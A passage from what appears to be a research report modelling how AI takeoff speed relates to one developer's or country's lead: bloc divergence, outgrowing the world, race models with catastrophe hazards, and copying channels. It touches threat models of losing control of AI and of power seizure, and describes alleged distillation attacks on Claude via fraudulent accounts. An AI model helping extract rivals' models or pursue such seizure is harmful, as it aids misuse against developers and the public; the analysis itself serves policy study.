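Much of this contrast comes from the assumed size of the policies. Medium denial cuts both β and μ by 20 percent, which weakens the hardware loop by cutting their product by 36 percent. But it lowers λx by only 0.04, and λx can be as high as 0.5. Even the strong version, which lowers λx by 0.06, would turn only about 12 percent of the positive draws negative. A policy that reduced λx by 0.3 might do much better, but the simulations don't include one.

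Sytsma also concludes that the timing of an intervention matters more than its strength. That fits the runs with a positive λx, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it starts early and far fewer if it starts late. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial works almost equally well there at any of the earlier starting points, while moving from weak to strong denial with the same starting point raises the success rate from 30 to 93 percent.

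### Why a fifth of the runs converge

The convergent share can be calculated without running a simulation. λx ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of draws are positive, and each of those runs must diverge. The follower's catch-up in deployment and hardware can slow the gap's growth but can't reverse it within the chosen ranges.

That leaves 37.5 percent of draws in which convergence is possible. If hardware is the limiting factor, about 53 percent of these meet the stability condition for the hardware loop. They make up 20 percent of all draws, almost exactly the share in the simulations. If hardware were always plentiful, the deployment loop would make most of these draws diverge too, and only about 5 percent of all draws would converge.

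The head start can't affect this share because φ, ξ and ψ don't appear in the stability conditions. The steady 20 percent therefore comes from the equations and the ranges, and isn't evidence that a fifth of plausible futures converge. Sytsma warns against reading the results as forecasts, and mentions in a footnote that a positive λx automatically satisfies the condition for divergence. But the report also calls its two outcomes "robust", and a reader could easily take the shares as probabilities.

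The reported robustness checks don't address this problem, because none of them changes the upper end of the range for λx, which largely determines how many runs diverge. Sytsma reports that lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the share of divergent runs by less than one percentage point, and that a wider range for depreciation makes no material difference. Using a 50-fold threshold instead of a 100-fold one also changes little.

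### Where software speed enters the model

Sytsma derived that upper end from estimates of a software intelligence explosion:

λx = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the same annual growth rate of software as in the toy model, and m is how many times faster software improves once AI automates AI research. Sytsma used an m of 4, based on a rough estimate from Forethought that software might double every month or two instead of every six months. Sytsma set s, the fraction of software progress that matters for the bloc's technology as a whole, at 0.5. The value for θ (theta), the share of the leader's extra progress that remains an advantage after copying and leaks, is 0.25. The result is 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.5.

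The speed of AI progress enters the model only here, and the formula ties it directly to the growth of the gap. A larger m gives a larger λx as long as θ stays the same. Sytsma cites a finding that algorithms supply 40 to 60 percent of improvements in frontier AI, but this is evidence for s at most, and no comparable evidence supports a θ of 0.25.

The next table varies only θ, with m at 4, s at 0.5 and the lower end of the range at −0.30. The last column uses the calculation for binding hardware.

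| Share retained (θ) | Upper end of λx | Fastest doubling of the gap from λx alone | Draws with positive λx | Runs that converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never | 0% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 3.3 years | 41% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 62.5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 8 months | 78% | 12% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 4 months | 87.5% | 7% |

The share of runs that converge ranges from 7 to 53 percent, depending on how much of its extra progress the leader is assumed to keep. The value of m matters in the same way. If software improved six times as fast instead of four, with θ still at 0.25, the upper end would be 0.88.

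But θ probably depends on m. Followers with capable AI might copy faster, and a θ of 0.15 instead of 0.25 would cancel the increase in m from 4 to 6. If slow human spies and engineers did all the copying, faster research might instead raise θ. The link between faster AI progress and a faster-growing gap is therefore an assumption, which the simulations can't test because Sytsma fixed m and θ before drawing any parameters.

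The formula also applies only while the leader has automated AI research and the follower hasn't. That period could last months or perhaps a few years, but each run keeps the same λx for 20 years. In the toy model, the technology gap between two equal developers stopped growing once both had the same constant speed-up. A two-bloc model could represent this by lowering λx when the follower automates its own research, but it would need an equation for when that happens.

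There is also a problem with the units. The formula gives the rate at which software would add to the logarithmic gap, about 0.5 a year. But in the technology equation, Sytsma multiplies this number by the existing gap. The two uses agree only when the gap is exactly 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

Suppose the leader starts with technology about 10 percent better than the other bloc's, a gap of 0.1, and nothing else affects the gap. If software adds 0.5 to the gap each year, the leader's technology is three times as good after two years and 164 times as good after ten. If the gap instead grows in proportion to its size, with a λx of 0.5, the leader's technology is only 1.3 times as good after two years but 2.8 million times as good after ten. In the second version, small leads grow too slowly and large leads grow far too fast.

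The gap between the blocs grows slowly by the standards of a software explosion. At a λx of 0.5, the logarithmic gap doubles in 1.4 years, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold in that time. Even with the strongest hardware loop in Sytsma's ranges, doubling takes about a year when hardware is the bottleneck. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a gap of half a year of normal progress grew to 2.4 or ten years within six months, depending on the returns to software research. At a λx of 0.5, the smaller increase would take about three years and the larger six.

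The difference isn't entirely an error, because Sytsma measures the technology of a whole economy and assumes that it receives only an eighth of the software speed-up. Still, in the longest-running explosions, the gap in Davidson and Houlden's model opens within months and closes as software approaches its limits, while the gap in Sytsma's opens over years and never closes.

### A gap without a limit

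The limit is missing because the equations are linear, so each feedback keeps the same strength whether the leader is slightly ahead or a million times ahead. In the example above, the ratio between the blocs' technologies would have 957 digits after 20 years. Sytsma presents the linear equations as an approximation near a reference point, but a 20-year run with a high λx ends far from any such point.

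Catch-up could become easier as the gap grows, because the follower has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges this in a footnote and notes that if catch-up intensified with the gap, the gap would become very large but stay finite, rather than grow without limit.

How large the gap becomes depends on how quickly catch-up intensifies. Suppose λx starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1 for each unit of the technology gap. Without the other loops, the gap settles at 5, which makes the leader's technology about 150 times as good as the follower's. If λx falls by 0.25 for each unit, the gap settles at 2, and the leader's technology is only about seven times as good. In both cases a small lead would still grow at first, so a test of stability near parity would classify the run as divergent. The footnote's change could therefore leave the share of runs classified as divergent almost unchanged at 80 percent while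 greatly reducing the number that reach a hundredfold gap.

In Gan's equation, the gap settles where diffusion offsets the leader's faster research. Sytsma lets the research advantage grow with the gap. Even with the same rate of diffusion, a faster leader ends up with a larger but stable gap under Gan's assumption and a gap that keeps growing under Sytsma's. Choosing between the two assumptions requires evidence on whether a leader's research advantage grows as fast as its technology gap, and for how long.

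### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Sytsma cites Davidson's argument that a country could dominate through growth alone, which appears in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world. The arguments resemble each other, but what starts the divergence differs. Sytsma's equations use income per person, so a bloc's size has no effect, whereas Davidson's argument depends on size. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output. A larger economy then grows faster:

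Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is a country's initial output and k sets how strongly growth responds to size.

Suppose two countries start with 60 and 40 percent of their combined output and do not trade with or copy from each other. When the larger country's output has grown by a factor of M, it produces 1 + M/2 times as much as the smaller one. This ratio reaches 100 when M is 198, whatever the value of k. If the larger country's output initially grows by 10 percent a year, the smaller country is always five years behind. At 30 percent, it is always 20 months behind. Faster growth therefore shortens the lead in time without changing the ratio between the two countries' outputs when the leader reaches a given level of output.

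In Davidson's argument, once trade is included, a country or coalition needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

But no country makes everything that growth requires. Rebuilding the semiconductor supply chain alone would be a huge task. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, but a country that started with more than half of world output still has more than half afterwards. If its economy could later double every year or every week, it might soon recover what it lost. Separating gradually would reduce output less, and threatening to do so could get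 the country better terms of trade.

Davidson finds technological diffusion a more convincing objection. American AI companies would earn the most by combining their AI with other countries' workers, factories and raw materials. An AI sold to a German manufacturer might teach its workers to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. A government that wanted to outgrow everyone else would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks the United States could probably do this only with a large, coordinated effort, perhaps alongside its allies and against authoritarian countries, or after a small group had seized power.

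In a forum discussion of Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo said his point about slow leaks also applied to new products, because human engineers would still need months to take them apart and copy them. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as invention. They came closer to agreement once they specified how good the follower's AI would be. Davidson estimated that in a very fast software explosion, a follower six months behind might have a millionth of the leader's effective compute. He accepted that copying with the follower's AI could plausibly be too slow in that case.

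Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about how fast the leader could build physical industry. Davidson expected the software explosion to fizzle out, after which the follower would soon have equally good AI. The leader would need more than half of the world's useful physical capital before then. Kokotajlo thought six months might be enough. Davidson doubted that the number of factories and robots would double in under three months so soon after the explosion.

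The shorter that doubling time is, the more the same lead is worth, provided that the follower can't begin growing equally fast during the lead. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the world's capital and only its own capital grows during its six-month lead. It ends with 32 percent of the total if its capital doubles once a year, 57 percent if it doubles every three months, and 96 percent if it doubles every month.

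A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. In the scenario in Forethought's essay, a company monopolises the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would need nine doublings to overtake everyone else, so it would have to double its capital every month if its monopoly lasted another nine months. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected capital to double about once a year just after AI could do all human work. He later considered it more plausible because the company could start its industrial expansion at the end of the software explosion, with much better AI.

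Even a successful leader might lose its advantage when its technology reached a limit and others caught up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 60 percent of those resources while others resisted.

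Military force might also limit what a rich country could do with its wealth. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either because both can threaten nuclear retaliation. Davidson agreed that the essay had overlooked this, but replied that an economic lead large enough to bring a massive technological lead might eventually let a country disable its rivals' nuclear weapons.

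## What changes when competitors choose how fast to go?

In the models described so far, each developer or bloc moves as fast as its resources allow. Real developers can hold back, for example to test a system before building a stronger one, but they may be less willing to do so with a rival close behind. Race models let each competitor choose its speed in response to the others. In these models, a small gap can cause a fast takeoff, whereas the standard argument is that a fast takeoff leads to a large gap.

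### A close rival and a careless leader

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

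Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the top team is ahead by Δ. If the leader is too careful, the runner-up can overtake it by taking bigger risks. To do that, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so it would succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

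s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, meaning a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, a leader with a gap of 0.2 runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. With a gap of 0.6, the risk is 40 percent. The leader with the smaller gap also has a higher score for the same capability, because it gives up less speed for safety. However, the model does not represent time, so the score determines who finishes first but not when.

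Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the average gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When e is 1, the risk of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risks fall to 50 and 80 percent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ignorance is safest, since a leader can't respond to a rival it doesn't know is close.

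### Three labs and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the choice of speed on a calendar. Three identical labs race through the same takeoff as in Gan's model of a pause agreement, which starts at the Automated Coder. Capability F rises from 0 to 1:

monthly progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is a lab's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that the lab spends on capability research. φ(F) measures how productive research is with AI of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff. Each lab chooses x once and keeps to it. Safety research gets 5 percent of compute, and customers get the rest. With Gan's numbers, the solution is approximately

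takeoff in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 ÷ x)).

Takeoff takes 18 months with a research share of 50 percent and 22 months with a share of 25 percent. Halving the share adds only four months because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

Speed is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's calibration, each month of that research reduces all later danger by about 8 percent. The model measures danger by a hazard, the monthly rate at which humans lose control of AI or the AI fails catastrophically. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them stood to earn.

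Speed also brings rewards. A lab that finishes sooner gets its earnings sooner, and it has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Its probability of winning is

exp(−q × T) ÷ the sum of exp(−q × T) over all labs,

where T is a lab's takeoff time and q measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Gan sets q at 0.075 a month. A lab that arrives a year before two equally fast rivals then wins 55 percent of the time, instead of a third.

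Finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent through earlier earnings and by 2.5 percent through better odds of winning the prize. The lab counts only a third of the damage its speed might cause, because the other two labs would bear the rest. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month would cut the cumulative hazard of its own path by at least 3 × 2.75 percent, or about 0.083.

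A common rule that slows all three labs doesn't change their odds of winning, and it takes everyone's losses into account. Under it, another month of delay is worthwhile even if it cuts cumulative hazard by as little as 0.0025. The next table also shows what happens if only one of the two distortions disappears.

| What the labs respond to | Hazard cut needed to accept a month of delay | Research share | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
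|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the damage it threatens | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Each of the three racing labs hurries because it would gain by getting ahead. Since all three hurry, they finish on the same day and none ever has a lead.

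Adding competitors speeds up the race. In Gan's model, a race between two labs takes almost 28 months, and a race among four takes less than 15. Each new lab in that model adds its own compute, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing the same total resources among more firms also raises the industry's total speed, because the firms move resources from safety to speed. In their model, AGI is also expected sooner when each firm has more resources.

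Safety requirements can speed up the race too. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which shortens the takeoff to about 16 months. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to slow the race. This voluntary agreement, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

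### Where the 18 months comes from

The 18-month race is an input to Gan's model. It comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, as do the 75 percent probability of catastrophe and the number of labs. Gan assumed that labs spend half their compute on research, then chose q to make this each lab's best response to rivals that do the same, rather than estimating q from market data. Halving q would lengthen the race to 29 months, and doubling it would shorten it to under 15.

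The calculated figure of 69 months depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the best common research share rises to 0.72 percent, which implies a takeoff of about 48 months. The finding that racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow is more robust. It holds for any positive q and discount rate, provided that each additional month of delay is worth less than the one before.

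That condition can fail in short takeoffs. If takeoff at a 50 percent research share takes less than about 13 months, no value of q makes labs choose that share. A short takeoff spreads the same danger over fewer months, so each month of delay adds more exposure to dangerous AI. In an 18-month takeoff, a month of delay cuts cumulative hazard by 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and adds 0.026 through longer exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, the figures are 0.110 and 0.064. A lab whose rivals spend 50 percent on research would then do better either to slow almost to a stop or to spend as much as it can on research.

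The race itself doesn't disappear. Gan also kept q at 0.075 and let the labs choose their research shares again:

| Takeoff at a 50% research share | Takeoff when labs race | Takeoff under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months | 63 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 65 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 69 months |
| 24 months | 26 months | 74 months |
| 36 months | 39 months | 84 months |

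Racing widens the difference in takeoff time between fast and slow technologies, because labs race hardest where progress is already fastest. The slowest technology in the table takes four times as long as the fastest when the research share is the same, but more than five times as long when labs choose their own share. Under a common rule the difference shrinks to a third, since the labs then wait mainly for safety research. A forecast based only on compute and algorithms could therefore miss the takeoff time by years.

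The lead is zero in every row, regardless of takeoff speed, even though the hope of a lead is one of the main reasons the races are so fast. This result follows from the assumption that the labs are identical, so it can't show whether fast races between unequal labs produce long leads.

### Why sharing everything would slow the labs

In the toy model, copying shortened the lead without changing how fast the leader worked. In Gan's model, sharing research also changes how fast labs want to go. Suppose every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so all three work from the same frontier.

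When labs share a research frontier, a lab can no longer win the prize by doing more research, because its findings help its rivals as much as itself. Sharing also makes each lab give danger more weight relative to benefit. A lab working separately gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the damage it threatens. On a shared frontier, its research speeds up all three labs, so it gets only a third of the benefit as well. Each lab then weighs benefit against danger as the industry as a whole would, and the labs slow to 69 months without any rule. If the prize disappeared but the labs still worked separately, they would take 55 months.

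Public research can also speed up every lab, like the wind behind Kokotajlo's two cars. In Gan's equations, labs would cancel out this boost by doing less research of their own. Gan's labs care only about their earnings at the end, but real labs also earn revenue from better models during takeoff, so they might not cut back as far.

The slowdown also depends on the labs' fear of catastrophe. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous AI, and they would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Labs also have to publish their research in full and immediately. A lab that publishes six months late still has a six-month head start, which restores part of the reward for racing. Gan adds that labs could keep some research private and that foreign rivals could read whatever the labs publish.

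With those limits, sharing gives a reason to expect fast takeoffs and large leads to go together. Labs that share everything can't get ahead, so they have less reason to hurry than labs that keep their findings secret, which race because they can hope to get ahead. The link depends on the lead a lab could gain, which may be much larger than the lead any lab ends up with.

### When one competitor is already ahead

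In Gan's model, the labs move at different speeds only if one commits to holding back. Its two rivals then each choose the research share that is best for them. The takeoff times below follow from the arrival formula.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Rivals' takeoff | Rivals' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18 months | None |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 10 months |
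| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 14 months |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 49 months |

The rivals slow down a little as their lead grows, because they have less to gain by hurrying. This is the same direction as in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a larger gap lets the leader be more careful. If the prize were worth less compared with what each surviving lab keeps anyway, the rivals would instead respond to mild restraint by speeding up.

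In Gan's model, labs can't change speed once they have started. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a fixed maximum. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm moving at maximum speed, and a catastrophe can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

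If both firms race, the gap between them stays the same. The leader can instead slow to the pace of the safety threshold and let the follower catch up, and then both keep to that pace. When the danger is low, the firms can't sustain the slow pace. When it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium (a pattern in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour). Between these levels, racing and slowing down are both equilibria.

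In that middle range, two firms with the same technology could end up with fast progress and a lasting gap, or with slow progress and no gap. Speed and gap would be correlated across such cases because both depend on what the firms expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit if it also races and 0.3396 if it slows down, so it races. The same leader would slow down if it expected the follower to stop racing after drawing level.

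A wide gap can also make the leader less willing to slow down, since waiting for the follower means giving up a larger advantage. A close follower therefore makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but harder in *Racing to the Precipice*. The models differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once, and a careful leader risks losing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can slow down, see whether the follower does the same, and race again if it doesn't.

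The same difference reverses the effect of information. Firms often use models internally before releasing them. If a rival sees only released models, a firm can secretly build a lead before the rival responds. Suppose the safety threshold rises at half the maximum speed and firms release models six months after building them. A firm that secretly races would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh show that, at intermediate levels of danger, firms can keep to the slow pace only if this delay is short enough. A larger possible lead again makes a fast race more likely, even if neither firm has a lead at the start.

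### What if the lead is fixed in advance?

The 69-month takeoff assumes there are no competitors outside the common rule. In Gan's model of a pause agreement, a leader must spend at least 0.86 percent of its compute on research to stay ahead of a follower that keeps racing. The common rule allows only 0.06 percent, so a foreign follower that kept racing would overtake all three labs.

In Gan's racing model, if the labs can delay their arrival by at most 12 months, the best common rule is to spend 7.7 percent of compute on research. Takeoff then lasts 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent. The best rule uses the full 12-month delay, and would use all of any longer delay allowed, until takeoff reached 69 months. In this model, a country with a longer lead over foreign rivals can have a slower takeoff, provided its own labs cooperate.

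In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator could promise with such an allowance. The regulator wants to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and delay no capability by more than 12 months compared with full speed. The rival appears only as this limit, which equals the catch-up time in Gan's model of a pause agreement.

The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without safety research, the hazard from the final AI would be 57 times the ceiling. Labs have at most 30 months to reduce it, the 18-month takeoff plus the 12-month delay. Even if they spent all their compute on safety research, that research would have to be at least 0.57 times as productive as in Gan's main calibration. A workable policy requires 0.69 times the productivity in that calibration. Under that policy, labs do only safety research for a year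 and then follow the full-speed path, while using the chips they have gained in the meantime to continue safety research.

Gan then lengthens the full-speed takeoff from 18 to 36 months but keeps the allowance at 12 months, which gives the labs 48 months in total. The final AI is more dangerous and the ceiling is tighter, but the required productivity still falls to 0.50 for any policy and 0.59 for the workable one. A slower takeoff seems to make both promises easier to keep.

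This conclusion assumes that the allowance doesn't change with takeoff speed. In Gan's equation, the minimum productivity for any policy to work is inversely proportional to the total time available. If a 36-month takeoff came with an allowance of only six months, this minimum would be 0.57, so doubling the length of takeoff wouldn't help. If the allowance doubled to 24 months along with the takeoff, the minimum would be 0.40.

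Either change could happen, for the reasons shown in the toy model. The allowance could also shrink within a single takeoff, as catch-up time did during the pause in Gan's model. A regulator who uses the same 12-month allowance for every takeoff could therefore promise a longer delay than the country's lead allows.

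## How do copying, theft and cheaper training change the link between speed and lead?

The length of the delay a regulator can promise depends on how fast a rival can copy. Gan's pause model and the toy model both represent all copying with a single monthly rate, δ. In the toy model, the lead in months stayed the same when research sped up but δ didn't change, and shrank when both increased. Which case is realistic depends on how the rival copies, because spying, hiring a competitor's staff and using a publicly sold model work at very different speeds.

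### What sets the pace of each channel?

A channel keeps pace with the leader if each advance reaches followers soon after the leader makes or releases it. Its pace may instead depend on the follower's own AI and chips, or on people, who take about as long to change jobs or recruit a spy however fast AI is improving.

Published methods have mostly spread at the speed of human researchers, because the follower's staff have to make them work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. If AI did this work, methods would spread at the speed of the follower's AI. The follower would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader kept advancing.

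Leaders also publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that improvements now spread mainly through employees who switch companies.

Researchers change employers at a human pace, though one researcher can take a great deal of knowledge with them. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that an algorithmic secret may fit in a single sentence. But researchers also move from followers to leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living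 costs.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower can start collecting outputs as soon as the leader puts a model on sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. How long the training then takes depends on the follower's own speed.

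Released weights tie followers' progress even more closely to the leader's, because anyone with enough chips can run the model on the day it comes out. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with details of its training. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that R1 came out only four months after OpenAI introduced o1, the model it matched.

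Theft starts out at human speed, at least while humans plan the break-ins. A thief who gets a leading model's weights, a file of perhaps several terabytes, can run the model and build on it without repeating the training. A thief who gets only the algorithms still has to train a model, at the follower's own speed.

Toner lists three known cases of theft. In 2023 a hacker took information about OpenAI's methods from its internal messages. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies. None of these cases involved a frontier model's weights.

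### Why does cheaper training spread capabilities without closing the gap?

A follower can also reach an old capability without copying a particular rival, because training gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. In Pilz and colleagues' model,

performance = f_a(f_h(investment)),

where f_h converts dollars into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Better hardware improves the first function and better algorithms the second. Together they produce an access effect, which lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, and a performance effect, which raises what a given budget can achieve.

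A simple example shows both effects. Suppose that hardware gives twice as much computation per dollar every 24 months, and that algorithms become twice as efficient every eight months. A dollar of training then achieves twice as much every six months. Three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on each training run, and training a model with capability X costs $1 billion today. The last three columns show what each developer's best model would have cost to train at the start.

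| Months from now | Cost of capability X | Large developer's model | Medium developer's model | Small developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 million |
| 20 | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 40 | $10 million | $100 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 60 | $1 million | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The medium developer reaches capability X after 20 months and the small one after 60. By then everyone has X, but the gap at the frontier is unchanged because the large developer always has ten times as much effective compute as the medium one.

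The lead in months follows from the ratio of budgets:

lead = log₂(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) × doubling time.

If efficiency doubled every three months instead of six, the medium developer would be only ten months behind, though the gap in effective compute would still be tenfold. Faster progress shortens the lead in time but doesn't change the gap in effective compute when everyone benefits equally from cheaper training.

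Pilz and colleagues doubt that everyone benefits equally. Large developers have increased their spending faster than others, doubling it about every two years. If the large developer in the example does this and the medium one doesn't, the medium developer will need another 26 months to match a capability that the large one reaches two years from now.

Secrecy matters more, and it can make faster progress lengthen the lead instead of shortening it. If the medium developer gets the hardware improvements but none of the algorithms, and invents none itself, it needs 80 months to reach X, compared with 20 months when the algorithms are public. If algorithms improve ten times as fast, the wait with public algorithms falls to 2.6 months. With secret algorithms, the wait for X stays at 80 months and the wait for each later capability grows.

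Even shared algorithms may help a small developer less than a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

### How much do followers gain from distillation?

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google, for example, uses it to make its small Gemini Flash models from larger ones. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission.

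Most figures on copying come from the companies that say they were copied. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million in about six weeks. In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The advisory described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

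*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and distillation a common practice. SCSP, an American think tank that favours stronger protection, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the counts are allegations nobody has independently verified. It adds that benchmark scores can't show how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own engineering.

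Even an accurate count of exchanges would show only how much data a follower collected, not how much its models improved. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold but doesn't remove it. If "severalfold" means fourfold, the medium developer in the example would be about eight months behind instead of 20. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, which is hard to reconcile with the advisory's description.

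How well distillation works also varies by subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into much smaller models, the smallest scored 84 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97 percent, but only 34 percent on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72 percent. Reasoning ability usually also requires large-scale training by trial and error, which a follower has to do itself.

A White House memo in April said that models built through unauthorised distillation don't fully match the original's performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A follower that adds its own research to what it copies could overtake the leader in some areas while trailing in most.

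### Can a follower skip the intermediate models?

A follower might gain more by using the leader's model to do research. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of compute bottlenecks, has questioned on these grounds whether AI-driven research would entrench the leader. If OpenAI's GPT-6 built GPT-7, which then built GPT-8, a follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 without paying for the research that led to GPT-7 and GPT-8. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter restrictions on China, alleges that Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their AI research.

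How much research the follower skips depends on what it gets. If it can only rent GPT-8, it can use the model to do excellent research, but it lacks the methods behind GPT-7 and GPT-8. The model may not be able to supply those methods, in which case the follower would have to use it to rediscover them. If the follower has both GPT-8's weights and the methods, it can start work on GPT-9 at once.

Suppose each generation takes the same amount of research, and each model does research twice as fast as the one before. The leader needs 12 months to build GPT-7, six to build GPT-8 and three to build GPT-9. When the leader finishes GPT-8, the follower has just built its equivalent of GPT-6. The leader keeps GPT-9 to itself. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips works a quarter as fast, as in the calculations based on Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

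| What the follower gets | Time to match GPT-9 with equal chips | Leader's lead with equal chips | Leader's lead if follower has a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 months | 18 months | 81 months |
| Use of GPT-7 | 15 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| Use of GPT-8 | 9 months | 6 months | 33 months |
| GPT-8's weights and methods | 3 months | None | 9 months |

Whitfill's objection is partly right. Access to GPT-8 cuts an 18-month lead by two-thirds, but the follower doesn't overtake in any row, because the leader can use GPT-8 too. The follower would get ahead only if it had more chips or the leader paused. It might be able to afford more chips, since it has saved the cost of two generations of research. Rhodium Group adds that quick imitation makes it harder to justify huge investments in new models. If investors held back, copying would slow the leader's takeoff as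 well as shorten its lead.

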